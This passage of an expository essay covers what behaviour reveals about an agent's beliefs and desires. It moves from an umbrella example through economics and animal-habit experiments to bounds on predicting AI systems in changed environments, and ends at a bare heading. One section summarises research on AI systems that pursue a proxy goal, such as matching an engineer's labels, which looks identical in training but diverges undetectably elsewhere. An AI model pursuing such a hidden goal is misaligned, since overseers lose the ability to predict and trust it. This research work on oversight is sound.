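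Some evidence is too weak or too strong to distinguish even H1 from H2. Under H2 she leaves the umbrella if the evidence is more than 1.75 times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one, while under H1 and H3 it must be more than four times as likely. A red sky is twice as likely before a dry day, so it would lead her to leave the umbrella only under H2.

Karni (2008) proves a more general result in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*. His agents observe something and then choose both a bet and an action that may influence what happens. For example, a woman may learn from a genetic test that she has a mutation that raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and then decide whether to have her ovaries removed. The operation doesn't change whether she has the mutation, but it affects her risk of cancer. Karni assumes that observations change beliefs but not tastes, and that some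 bets have payoffs that exactly offset how good or bad each outcome is in itself.

Karni shows that after any observation, exchanging probabilities for utilities multiplies the value of each action by a factor. If the factor is the same for every action, the agent's preferences stay the same, so they don't determine her probabilities. The factor can differ between actions only if the actions change the probabilities of the outcomes. The woman with the umbrella cannot influence the rain, so her choices after any number of red skies would not show whether H1 or H3 is true.

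When actions influence outcomes, an observer can describe an agent's current preferences correctly and still be wrong about what she will prefer after she learns something new. Karni gives the example of an insurer who attributes the wrong probabilities and utilities to a client. If new information requires a change to the policy, the insurer may offer one that the client will accept but that gives him no reason to take the precautions the insurer is counting on.

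An onlooker who only wants to predict bets on the weather does not face this danger. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, shows that the small gambles for money an agent would accept are enough to work out her best decision, even though the probabilities they reveal are distorted by how much a little extra money matters to her in each state. If H3 is true, the rental firm's figure of 0.8 is one of these distorted probabilities, and the firm can update it by Bayes' rule as if it were her real credence. After a red sky, the firm would arrive at 2/3 and correctly predict that she rents, although she thinks the chance of rain is 1/9.

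### A forecast of 40 per cent

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and she adopts his figure, whatever she believed before. Under H1, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she leaves it. Under H2 and H3, leaving it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Carrying it has an expected loss of 0.5 under H2 and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.875 under H3, so she carries it in both cases.

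| | Red sky: chance of rain | Red sky: cost of carrying / leaving | Red sky: she… | Forecast of 0.4: cost of carrying / leaving | Forecast of 0.4: she… |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.67 | 0.5 / 0.67 | carries | 0.5 / 0.4 | leaves |
| H2 | 0.11 | 0.5 / 0.44 | leaves | 0.5 / 1.6 | carries |
| H3 | 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.44 | carries | 0.875 / 1.6 | carries |
| H4 | any | – | carries | – | carries |
| H5 | 0.67 | −0.5 / −0.67 | carries | −0.5 / −0.4 | leaves |

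H3 predicts the same choice as H1 after the red sky and the same choice as H2 after the forecast. The forecast replaces her credence, so her choice then depends only on her utilities, which are quite different under H3 and H1. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind ask an agent to imagine such a change in credence, while the forecast actually produces it. If she adopted every forecast, an onlooker could keep raising the forecast probability until she picked up the umbrella. She would start carrying it at 0.5 under H1, 0.125 under H2 and just under 0.06 under H3.

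Assuming that "she adopts his figure" creates a difficulty, because the two hypotheses then differ in what she takes the forecast to be evidence for, as well as in what she believed before she heard it. If she is a Bayesian who moves from 0.8 to 0.4, she must regard the forecast as six times as likely before a dry day as before a rainy one. If she moves from 0.2 to 0.4, she must regard the same forecast as 2.67 times as likely before a rainy day as before a dry one.

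Suppose instead that under H3, as under H1, she treats the forecast as six times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. The probability she gives to rain then falls from 0.2 to 0.04. Carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.2 and leaving it 0.16, so she leaves it, as under H1. An onlooker who sees her leave it can therefore keep H3 by assuming that she did not take the forecaster at his word.

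Beliefs, desires and a way of choosing were enough to predict her behaviour on the old mornings. To predict what she does with new information, a hypothesis must also specify how she learns. This applies to the red sky too, since under H2 a woman who thought the sky's colour had nothing to do with the weather would go on carrying her umbrella. The onlooker may have good reason to assume that she trusts the forecaster. Perhaps she has often remarked on how accurate he is.

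### Asking people what they expect

Economists have often dealt with unknown beliefs by assuming that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know the true probabilities. The onlooker with the rain gauge made the same assumption when he used the town's rainfall to decide between H1 and H2. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers the assumption implausible in most cases. A young person trying to work out how a degree would affect her earnings faces the same problem as the labour economists who study the question, and those economists disagree with one another.

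A wrong assumption about beliefs can lead to a wrong conclusion about desires. In one model Manski describes, young people don't consider their own ability when they estimate what further schooling would earn them. A researcher who assumes they do consider it may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the financial returns at all.

Manski's other example is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that proposers care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for two kinds of proposer, each under three possible expectations about the responder. One kind wants as much money as possible for himself, and the other wants the product of the two players' payoffs to be as large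 as possible, which is a strong form of fairness. With $12 to share, the best offers are as follows.

| How likely the proposer thinks the responder is to accept | Self-interested proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 for an offer of nothing, rising steadily to certainty at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| The offer divided by what the proposer would keep, reaching certainty at $6 | $6 | $6 |
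| Zero for an offer of nothing, rising steadily to certainty at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, so we can't tell from an offer of $6 whether the proposer is fair. Telling proposers how responders behave might help, depending on what that behaviour is. If all proposers came to expect the pattern in the top row, the self-interested ones would offer $3 and the fair ones $6. If they came to expect the pattern in the middle row, they would all offer $6, and the experimenter still couldn't tell which ones were fair.

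Manski recommends asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. Economists have increasingly done this since the early 1990s, asking about job loss, income, stock market returns and much else. The answers can replace guesses about what people currently believe, but they don't explain how people learn. Manski acknowledges that predicting choices in a new setting may require understanding how people would form their expectations there.

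### Students who found out what graduates earn

In *Determinants of College Major Choice*, Wiswall and Zafar (2011) measured students' beliefs before and after changing them, to find out how much expected earnings influence American students' choice of major. Students who expect to earn a lot in economics often choose it, but students who like economics may also expect to do well out of it. Wiswall and Zafar point out that data from a single survey, even one that records expectations, are compatible with students who care nothing about earnings or ability and simply like some subjects more than others. Ruling this out from such data requires assumptions about how tastes vary.

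In 2010 Wiswall and Zafar surveyed New York University students online and analysed the answers of 488. The students estimated what they would earn with a degree in each of four subject groups or with no degree, and how likely each outcome was. They answered similar questions about their ability, hours of work and marriage prospects. They also estimated what American graduates in general earned, and many were far off. On average, they overestimated the earnings of women with degrees in economics or business by 31 per cent. The researchers then showed them the true figures and asked again about their own prospects and plans. The two sets of answers were only minutes apart, so it is reasonable to assume that the students' liking for each subject had not changed.

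Before receiving the information, students who expected 1 per cent higher earnings in a subject, relative to the humanities, gave a relative probability of graduating in it that was about 1.6 per cent higher. When Wiswall and Zafar compared each student's answers before and after the information, a 1 per cent increase in relative expected earnings went with an increase of only about 0.15 per cent in that relative probability. This estimate is not clearly different from zero (p = 0.144). It rises to 0.275 per cent, and becomes statistically significant, if we exclude cases in which students revised their expected earnings by more than $50,000. Both estimates are far below 1.6 per cent, which suggests that most of the original association came from tastes correlated with expected earnings.

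An observer who assumed that the students' new beliefs about their own earnings would fully reflect the new information would have been badly wrong. Students raised their estimate of their own earnings by only about 0.08 per cent for every 1 per cent by which they had underestimated what graduates earned. They may have had good reasons, because they knew things about themselves that national averages did not cover. Wiswall and Zafar asked the students for their beliefs again, so they did not need a theory of how the students learned.

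They did have to assume that the information changed nothing relevant that they hadn't asked about, and they concede that this could be false in two ways. Students who learn that a job pays well may infer that it is unpleasant, or reading about salaries may make them care more about money. "Taste" is also a broad category here that includes the trouble of switching subjects, and the estimated response was nearly twice as large among students in their first two years. The experiment measured what students thought they would do. A later survey of some participants suggests that the changes in their beliefs and plans lasted, but the experiment did not establish that the information changed what anyone studied.

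### When getting wet stops mattering

Suppose the woman with the umbrella takes a job at a swimming pool and no longer minds arriving wet. Under H1, H2 and H3, carrying the umbrella still has an expected disutility of 0.5 and leaving it at home now has none, so she leaves it. Under H5, she no longer enjoys a soaking but still enjoys carrying the umbrella, so she perversely leaves it too. She keeps carrying it only under H4, where she takes it out of habit.

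A smaller change in the same desire would not separate the other hypotheses either. If her feelings about getting wet weaken to a fraction r of their original strength, the expected disutility of leaving the umbrella becomes 0.8 × r under H1, H2 and H3, so all three predict that she stops carrying it when r falls below 0.625. Changing this desire can therefore show whether she carries the umbrella because of her feelings about getting wet, but it cannot show how likely she thinks rain is.

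Psychologists do this to rats with a standard test called outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in 1981. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by following them with an injection that causes nausea. Finally, they put the rat back with the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If it still delivered pellets, the rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something it dislikes.

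After a moderate amount of training, rats press less for the devalued food than for food they still want. This rules out the rat's equivalent of H4, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing regardless of what pressing leads to. The rat has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it didn't want, so it must combine what it learned about the lever with what it later learned about the pellets. Adams reported in 1982 that after much longer training, rats keep pressing for the devalued food. De Wit and her co-authors follow the usual practice of calling this a habit.

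### Testing for belief as well as desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that it results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will bring about that outcome. Devaluing the food tests only for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes what the action brings about. If we gave the woman an umbrella so full of holes that it kept off no rain, she would leave it at home under every hypothesis except H4.

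The omission schedule is a severe form of this test. An animal gets food only if it does *not* do what it is inclined to do, such as approach the place where the food appears. If it keeps approaching and losing the food, it does not seem to be acting on a belief about what approaching achieves. But one could always say that it has a false belief, just as one can defend H3 by saying that the woman distrusts the forecaster.

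Heyes and Dickinson answered critics in *Folk psychology won't go away* (1995). They presented data on animals that kept approaching under an omission schedule, and argued that this behaviour could not be rational because being rewarded for withdrawing made the animals approach again. A rational animal that got food by staying away would learn to stay away. They also stressed that no single experiment can definitively refute a belief–desire explanation, but complained that the evolutionary approach their critics favoured protected such explanations from ever being rejected, even as evidence built up.

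Passing both tests would not distinguish between H1, H2, H3 and H5, since all four predict that the woman responds to the new job and to the ruined umbrella. Even the perverse chooser of H5, whose desires are the reverse of H1's, meets both requirements, because her choices depend on what her actions lead to and how much she likes the results.

### Does practice turn people's choices into habits?

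If long training makes rats insensitive to devaluation, it might do the same to people. H4 could then become true of the woman over the years, even if H1 was true when she bought the umbrella. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to confirm that long training has this effect on people. After eating their fill of one snack, people who had practised pressing keys for snacks for three days were less sensitive to its devaluation than people who had practised for one day.

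In 2018, when this was still the only experiment to have shown the effect of long practice in people, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it. In Experiment 1A, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to one wrist or the other, and the experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes. Experiment 1B replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises and the electrodes with earpieces. In Experiment 2, participants earned coins by pressing keys and then heard that some of the coins had become worthless. Experiments 3A and 3B, in New York and Amsterdam, repeated Tricomi's procedure with snacks.

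The Bayes factor in the last column of the table is how many times more probable the data are under a model in which practice does not change the effect of devaluation than under a model in which it does. A value below 1 favours the model in which practice changes the effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Least and most practice | Bayes factor against an effect of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, shocks | 74 | 2 and 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
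| 1B, noises | 72 | 4 and 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| 2, coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| 3A, snacks | 64 | about 1,900 and 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| 3B, snacks | 51 | about 2,100 and 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The first two results are weak evidence either way, and the other three are moderate evidence against an effect. In Experiment 1B, the group with an intermediate amount of practice differed from the group with the least, but the group with the most practice did not. In all five experiments, people cut back more on responses that no longer served a purpose than on those that still did. In Experiment 1A, they reduced their responses by 74 per cent for the disconnected electrode and by 2 per cent for the other one.

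This rules out that people's responses in these tasks had become pure habits. Habits may still have played a part, since participants kept making some responses for things that had lost their value, especially in the two snack experiments. More practice might also have had an effect. De Wit and her co-authors mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254, whereas the woman with the umbrella has had years to form hers.

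The experiments also differ in what they changed. Eating too many M&Ms makes people want them less. Disconnecting an electrode changes what a person expects to happen if she doesn't press the pedal, though she still wants to avoid shocks. If she keeps pressing, she may be acting from habit, or she may not quite believe that the electrode is disconnected. De Wit and her co-authors asked participants about this and found that those with little practice and those with extensive practice were about equally confident that no shock would come.

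They also point out that the test cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak control by goals, as either could make someone carry on despite the devaluation. In some studies, people with obsessive–compulsive disorder were less sensitive to devaluation than others. Researchers had often taken this as evidence of overactive habits, but the patients may instead have found it harder to act on their goals.

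*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game that participants played on their phones in everyday life. People with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation, as the theory of habits predicts. But the more engaged players, who had practised more and collected more rewards, were more likely to remain sensitive. Sensitivity to devaluation therefore probably depends on more than the number of repetitions.

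Changing what a response achieves has not proved a better way to find habits. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a test in which responding prevents the reward, much like an omission schedule, and it did not detect habit induction.

An agent may also fail to respond to devaluation simply because the outcome has not lost enough value. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that an experimenter may then mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. If the job at the swimming pool reduced the woman's dislike of getting wet by a third, leaving the umbrella would still have an expected disutility of 0.53 under H1, H2 and H3. She would go on carrying it for the same reasons as before, and an onlooker who thought she no longer minded the rain would attribute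 this to habit.

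## Changed environments: how far past behaviour limits future choices

An onlooker who knows what an agent wants and how she chooses may still be unable to predict what she will do when her environment changes. If the woman with the umbrella moves to a windy coast, her choice will depend partly on what she thinks wind does to umbrellas, which her behaviour in a calm town may not have shown. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an agent's past behaviour limits what it could do in a changed environment. They have AI systems in mind, but their mathematics applies to any agent that meets their assumptions.

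### What Bellot and colleagues assume

A structural causal model represents the agent's beliefs. Its unobserved factors have a probability distribution, and once we fix their values, its equations determine everything else. Another such model describes the real environment. The model of the agent's beliefs only has to account for the agent's behaviour and need not resemble anything inside the agent's head or circuits.

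The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility under its own model. The onlooker can observe the utility, which lies between 0 and 1. Finally, the agent is right about what its decisions do in the environment where the onlooker has watched it (for an AI system, its training environment). For each decision available there, its model gives all the variables the same probabilities as the real environment does. Bellot and colleagues call this property grounding.

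These assumptions would settle the dispute about the umbrella. If the woman is grounded, her credence in rain matches the true frequency. If an onlooker can observe her utilities, the onlooker knows how much she minds getting wet. If she maximises expected utility, she is not acting out of habit or perversity. The onlooker can still be unsure what she would expect if part of the environment changed, because different equations can produce the same probabilities.

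### Two models of the same patients

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease, treatment 0 and treatment 1. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. An unobserved factor, which covers things like fitness and attitudes to health, divides patients into five equally common types.

The system will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers under treatments 0 and 1, according to two models the system might have.

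| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | In training: 0 / 1 | With the drug, first model: 0 / 1 | With the drug, second model: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | level 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | level 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | level 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | level 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
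| Recovery rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models imply the same results in training, so the system is grounded with either one and prefers treatment 1 in training. Once patients take the drug, it prefers treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at level 1 in training. More training data of the same kind would not distinguish the models, which illustrates the causal hierarchy theorem.

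### How low the preference gap can go

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions as the expected utility of one minus that of the other, under the agent's model. With the drug, the gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under the first model and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 under the second. To predict the system's choice, the onlooker needs to know the lowest value the gap can take across all models that fit the data.

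Types 1 and 4 make up 40 per cent of patients. Their blood pressure is already at level 1, so fixing it there changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 cures both types, which adds 0.4 to its recovery rate, and treatment 0 cures only type 4, which adds 0.2. The system could believe that any share of the other 60 per cent would recover, from none to all. The recovery rate it expects with the drug therefore lies between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0.

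The gap in favour of treatment 1 is smallest when treatment 1 does as badly as possible and treatment 0 as well as possible. If Z is blood pressure, Y is recovery, and P₀ and P₁ are the training probabilities under each treatment, the two minimum gaps are:

Treatment 1 over treatment 0: P₁(Z=1, Y=1) + P₀(Z=1, Y=0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

Treatment 0 over treatment 1: P₀(Z=1, Y=1) + P₁(Z=1, Y=0) − 1 = 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8

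The second model in the table reaches the minimum gap of −0.4. In the other direction, the minimum is −0.8, but the first model reaches only −0.6. To reach −0.8, the system would have to believe that, at level 1, treatment 1 cures all patients of types 2, 3 and 5 and treatment 0 cures none of them. Both minimum gaps are negative, so the onlooker can't rule out either treatment. The data have narrowed the possibilities a little, because without them either gap could have been as low as −1.

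### When the onlooker can rule out a decision

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if the onlooker can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if he can rule out all but one. If the agent is choosing between two treatments, the definitions are equivalent. With more options, weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision he can rule out is the dangerous one.

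Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for weak predictability when an intervention sets some variables Z to the values z and the agent has information c about the case, such as the patient's age. Suppose that under a decision d, a share n of training cases had both the values z and the information c, with an average utility of m, and a share r had some other value of Z. Write n*, m* and r* for the same quantities under another decision d*. The onlooker can rule out d* if and only if, for some choice of d:

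m · n / (n + r) > (m* · n* + r*) / (n* + r*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in the agent's model, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. As far as the onlooker can tell, the agent may expect every case in which Z had some other value to show the information c after the intervention, with a utility of 0 under d and 1 under d*. Bellot and colleagues prove that a model with these beliefs can always fit the data, so the condition cannot be weakened.

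The condition is simpler if the agent has no information about the individual case and its decisions do not affect Z. Let p be the share of training cases in which Z already had the value z. The onlooker can rule out d* if the average utility of d in those cases exceeded that of d* by more than (1 − p)/p. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this can only happen if p is above one half. In the medical example p is 0.4, so no results from patients at level 1 could have ruled out a treatment.

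Among those patients, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half. With the same cure rates, the onlooker could have ruled out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of the training patients had been at level 1. Past behaviour is therefore most informative when the changed environment resembles cases that were already common.

The condition does not depend on which decision the agent took in training. It contains only probabilities of results given a decision. A grounded agent's choices in training follow from those same probabilities, so observing them adds no information. Someone who had run a randomised trial of both treatments, and who trusted the assumptions, could calculate the bounds without observing the agent.

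The observer needs results for every decision, including those the agent thinks inferior. If a woman carries her umbrella every morning, the observer never sees what happens when she leaves it at home. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the requirement may be reasonable if the system explores for a while before it commits to a course of action.

### Data from other environments

The onlooker may also have watched the agent in environments where some of the relevant variables were already fixed. Suppose the new hospital will fix patients' blood pressure at level 1 and put them all on a low-salt diet. In the original environment, only 20 per cent of patients had both. But the agent has also worked, and is grounded, in a clinic where everyone is on the diet and 70 per cent of patients are at level 1. In both the original environment and the clinic, treatment 1 cures all the patients who are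 on the diet and at level 1, and treatment 0 cures half of them.

From the original environment alone, the onlooker knows that the system expects treatment 1 to cure at least 20 per cent of patients in the new hospital and treatment 0 to cure at most 10 + 80 = 90 per cent. From the clinic, he knows that it expects treatment 1 to cure at least 70 per cent and treatment 0 at most 35 + 30 = 65 per cent, so he can rule out treatment 0. Theorem 2 generalises this by taking, for each pair of decisions, the highest minimum for one and the lowest maximum for the other, even if they come from different environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment in which some variables are already fixed always gives bounds at least as tight as those from the original environment.

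An observer who sees an agent respond to enough different interventions may not need bounds. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem that if an agent responds optimally to every local intervention and we know its utility, its behaviour almost always reveals the relevant causal model exactly. Richens and Everitt proved a similar theorem in 2024.

### Changes of an unknown kind

The drug fixed blood pressure at a known level. Suppose instead that the system learns that the way blood pressure is determined will change, but not how. According to Theorem 3, the onlooker then can't rule out any decision, whatever the data.

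The system might believe that every patient's blood pressure will switch to the other level, where treatment 1 cures nobody and treatment 0 cures everybody. This belief fits any training data, because no patient in training was at the level they are about to switch to. It makes the preference gap for treatment 1 equal to −1. Reversing the treatments' roles makes it 1, so the gap could be anything from −1 to 1.

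Some information about the new environment helps. Suppose the system moves to a group of older patients and knows that 90 per cent of them are at level 1, but not why. In a group of 100, treatment 1 could fail at level 1 only for the 60 patients of types 2, 3 and 5, so it cures at least 30 of the 90 patients at that level. Treatment 0 could cure at most 80 of them. For patients at level 1, the cure rate under treatment 1 minus the rate under treatment 0 is therefore at least 30/90 − 80/90, or about −0.56.

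In the other direction, the formula in Theorem 4 gives −1, which is uninformative. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not always as tight as possible. Here, treatment 0 must cure at least 10 of the 90 patients and treatment 1 can cure at most all 90, so the gap is at least −0.89, but the onlooker still can't rule out either treatment.

### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumptions one at a time and recalculate the minimum gaps for patients who take the drug.

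| What the onlooker assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a closely related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The system pursues a goal with no known link to recovery | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the system is only approximately grounded, meaning that the probability it assigns to any event in training may differ from the true one by up to 0.1. The figures in this row are the lowest gaps found in a simulation that drew random distributions within that distance. The true minimum gaps are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. For example, the system might assign a probability of 0.3 to a patient being at level 1 and recovering under treatment 1, when the true probability is 0.4, and 0.1 to a patient being at level 1 and failing to recover under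 treatment 0, when the true probability is 0.2. The first gap is then 0.3 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.6.

In the third row, the system has its own measure of health, which the onlooker can't observe. He knows only that the system counts at least 90 per cent of patients who recover by the ordinary measure as successes. By the system's measure, treatment 1 then has a success rate of at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Treatment 0 could have a rate of 1, because the system might also count patients who don't recover by the ordinary measure as successes. The gap is therefore at least −0.64. If the 90 per cent falls to zero, so that nothing links the two measures, the onlooker learns nothing about what the system will do.

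In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate this problem of unobserved goals with an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. It learns from the labels of a human engineer who makes no mistakes in training. The agent may come to aim at the correct label or at the label the engineer would give. These goals lead to the same behaviour in training, but to different behaviour on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that when two such goals are indistinguishable in training, a training method that could produce any agent that performs well there may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

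They describe the earlier paper as covering only substitute goals that stay correlated with the real one when the environment changes. The medical example is slightly more general, since it requires the correlation only in training and allows the system to value anything in cases that training did not include. This generality is one reason the bounds are so wide.

The onlooker can also allow for an agent that doesn't notice small differences in utility. He can then rule out a decision only by showing that another is better by more than some fixed margin.

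By contrast, knowing more about the agent's causal beliefs narrows the bounds. For instance, if the system believed that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect the cure rates among patients at level 1 to apply to everyone who took the drug. It would then expect treatment 1 to cure all of them and treatment 0 to cure half, so the onlooker could be sure it would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues suggest that developers might tell a system such facts. This would help the onlooker only if the system believed them.

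### Whether the agent thinks it is being fair

By one well-known definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been just as good for them had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. An agent with a causal model has implicit beliefs about whether a decision is fair in this sense, but Theorem 5 shows that the agent's behaviour reveals almost nothing about those beliefs.

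Suppose members of one group get an average utility of 0.7 from a decision. The agent might believe that they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 if they had belonged to the other group, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the group's actual average, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An onlooker can therefore never conclude from behaviour that the agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds a similar limit when an onlooker uses an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to recover a model of how actions change the environment. Even with that model, the onlooker cannot answer such counterfactual questions without further assumptions about the unobserved factors.

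Bellot and colleagues also bound the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that a decision harms someone, meaning that the person would have done well under a baseline decision but does badly under the chosen one. Their formula seems to be wrong, because it gives a probability of harm of 1 when both treatments always work and nobody could be harmed. It appears to describe the chance that the patient would recover under both treatments. The standard lower bound for harm is the baseline's recovery rate minus the chosen treatment's, or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is the baseline's recovery rate or the chosen treatment's failure rate, whichever is smaller. In training, the chance that treatment 1 harms a patient compared with treatment 0 is therefore between 0 and 0.4. It is 0.2 in both models in the table, since only type 3 would have done better with treatment 0.

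### Giving the agent goals

An onlooker who can choose an agent's goals can learn more than one who only watches. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an onlooker who sets the goals can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices, provided the agent is good at achieving a wide range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

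The method recovers how the environment actually works, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues note that assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model would yield something like its beliefs. In either case, the observer has to know that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent is not competent, the observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent.

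### Applying the bounds to people

The assumptions suit an AI system that learns by trial and error from a reward its developers record, although even that system may come to pursue something else. They suit people less well, mainly because nobody records a person's utility. The LessWrong post *Poker example: (not) deducing someone's preferences* imagines Alice playing against Bob. She may call because she wants to win money and thinks she has the better hand, or because she wants to lose to Bob and thinks she has the worse one. An onlooker who treated her winnings as her utility might have her goal backwards. If nothing links what he measures to what she wants, his case falls in the last row of the table, where no amount of data limits what she might do. An observer can do better where such a link is plausible, for instance by assuming that most patients want to recover.

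People are also often wrong about what their actions do, and experience may not correct them. For example, a man might have a hot bath whenever he feels a cold coming on, because he believes the cold would otherwise last a month. Each cold is over in a week, as he expected, so he keeps having baths and never discovers that his colds would last a week without them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models this as a steady state, in which an agent does what she believes is best and never sees results that give her a reason to revise her beliefs. The man is right about what happens when he has a bath but wrong about what would happen if he didn't, so he isn't grounded. If hot water became very expensive, an onlooker who assumed he was grounded would expect him to give up the baths, but he might pay a great deal to keep them.

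Finally, an agent, including an AI system, may have accurate beliefs and ordinary desires and still not act on them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves around a simple grid world described in text. The researchers estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its reports, and infer its preferences from its behaviour. They use these estimates to find out whether a poor move comes from a false belief, an odd preference or a failure to act on its beliefs or preferences.

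A margin of error can account for an agent that overlooks small differences in utility, but not for one that ignores utility altogether. If the woman with the umbrella acts purely from habit, as in H4, she will carry it on the windy coast too, even if she knows the wind will wreck it.

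## What-if questions that have one answer although the hypothesis is undetermined

Suppose the woman's office offers her 0.4 coins for every morning she leaves her umbrella at home. Under H1 and H2, a coin is worth 1 to her in any weather, so her expected loss from leaving the umbrella falls from 0.8 to 0.4. That is less than the 0.5 she loses by carrying it, so she leaves it. H3 leads to the same choice as H1 from any set of options, so she leaves it under H3 too. An onlooker can predict her choice without knowing which of the three hypotheses is true.

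We can answer a what-if question without choosing a hypothesis exactly when every hypothesis compatible with the data gives the same answer. The hypotheses we have to consider depend on our assumptions as well as the data. For example, H4 also fits the old mornings, and under H4 she takes the umbrella from habit and forgoes the coins. The question about the office's offer therefore has a single answer only if the onlooker has some other reason to rule out habit. Most work that applies this criterion starts with an assumption about how the person chooses, then examines which of the remaining differences between hypotheses matter.

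### How much ambiguity a use can tolerate

In reward learning, a program infers a reward function from data, such as demonstrations of a task or people's judgements about which of two attempts at it was better. People then use the reward function, usually to work out how a machine should act. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare the ambiguity a data source leaves about the reward function with the ambiguity a particular use can tolerate.

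Imagine sorting all possible reward functions into groups, with two in the same group if they would produce exactly the same data. Unlimited data would show which group contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is. Now sort the reward functions again by what they imply for the intended use, for instance by which behaviour they make optimal. The use tolerates the ambiguity if no group from the first sorting is split up in the second. In symbols, let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be the answer we want from it. The data are sufficient if, for any two reward functions,

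f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study, including the choices of a noisily rational agent, are enough to work out optimal behaviour in the environment that the data came from, despite the remaining ambiguity. One exception is a set of error-free comparisons between pairs of attempts. These show only which attempt is better, but when actions have uncertain results, the best choice also depends on how much better it is. A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative, because her error rate shows how much better one attempt is than the other, just as the umbrella carrier's wavering did for her two options. But this works only if her errors follow the formula that the learner assumes.

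A change in the environment can make the answer depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a courier can take the main road, which is worth 2 to her, or a shortcut that makes her early half the time and late half the time. Being early might be worth 4 and being late −2, both might be worth 1, or she might like to dawdle, so that being early is worth −2 and being late 4. The shortcut is worth 1 on average in all three cases, so she prefers the main road, and even if she occasionally took the shortcut by mistake, that would not show which case is true. If roadworks then finish and the shortcut makes her early nine times out of ten, its average value becomes 3.4, 1 or −1.4 respectively, and she switches to it only in the first case.

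Skalse and colleagues prove that, for all the actions whose outcome probabilities change, we can choose any average rewards in the new environment and find a reward function that produces them and still fits the old data. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Economists often let payoffs depend only on the agent's situation and the chosen action, which removes this ambiguity but leaves another.

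### Dynamic discrete choice

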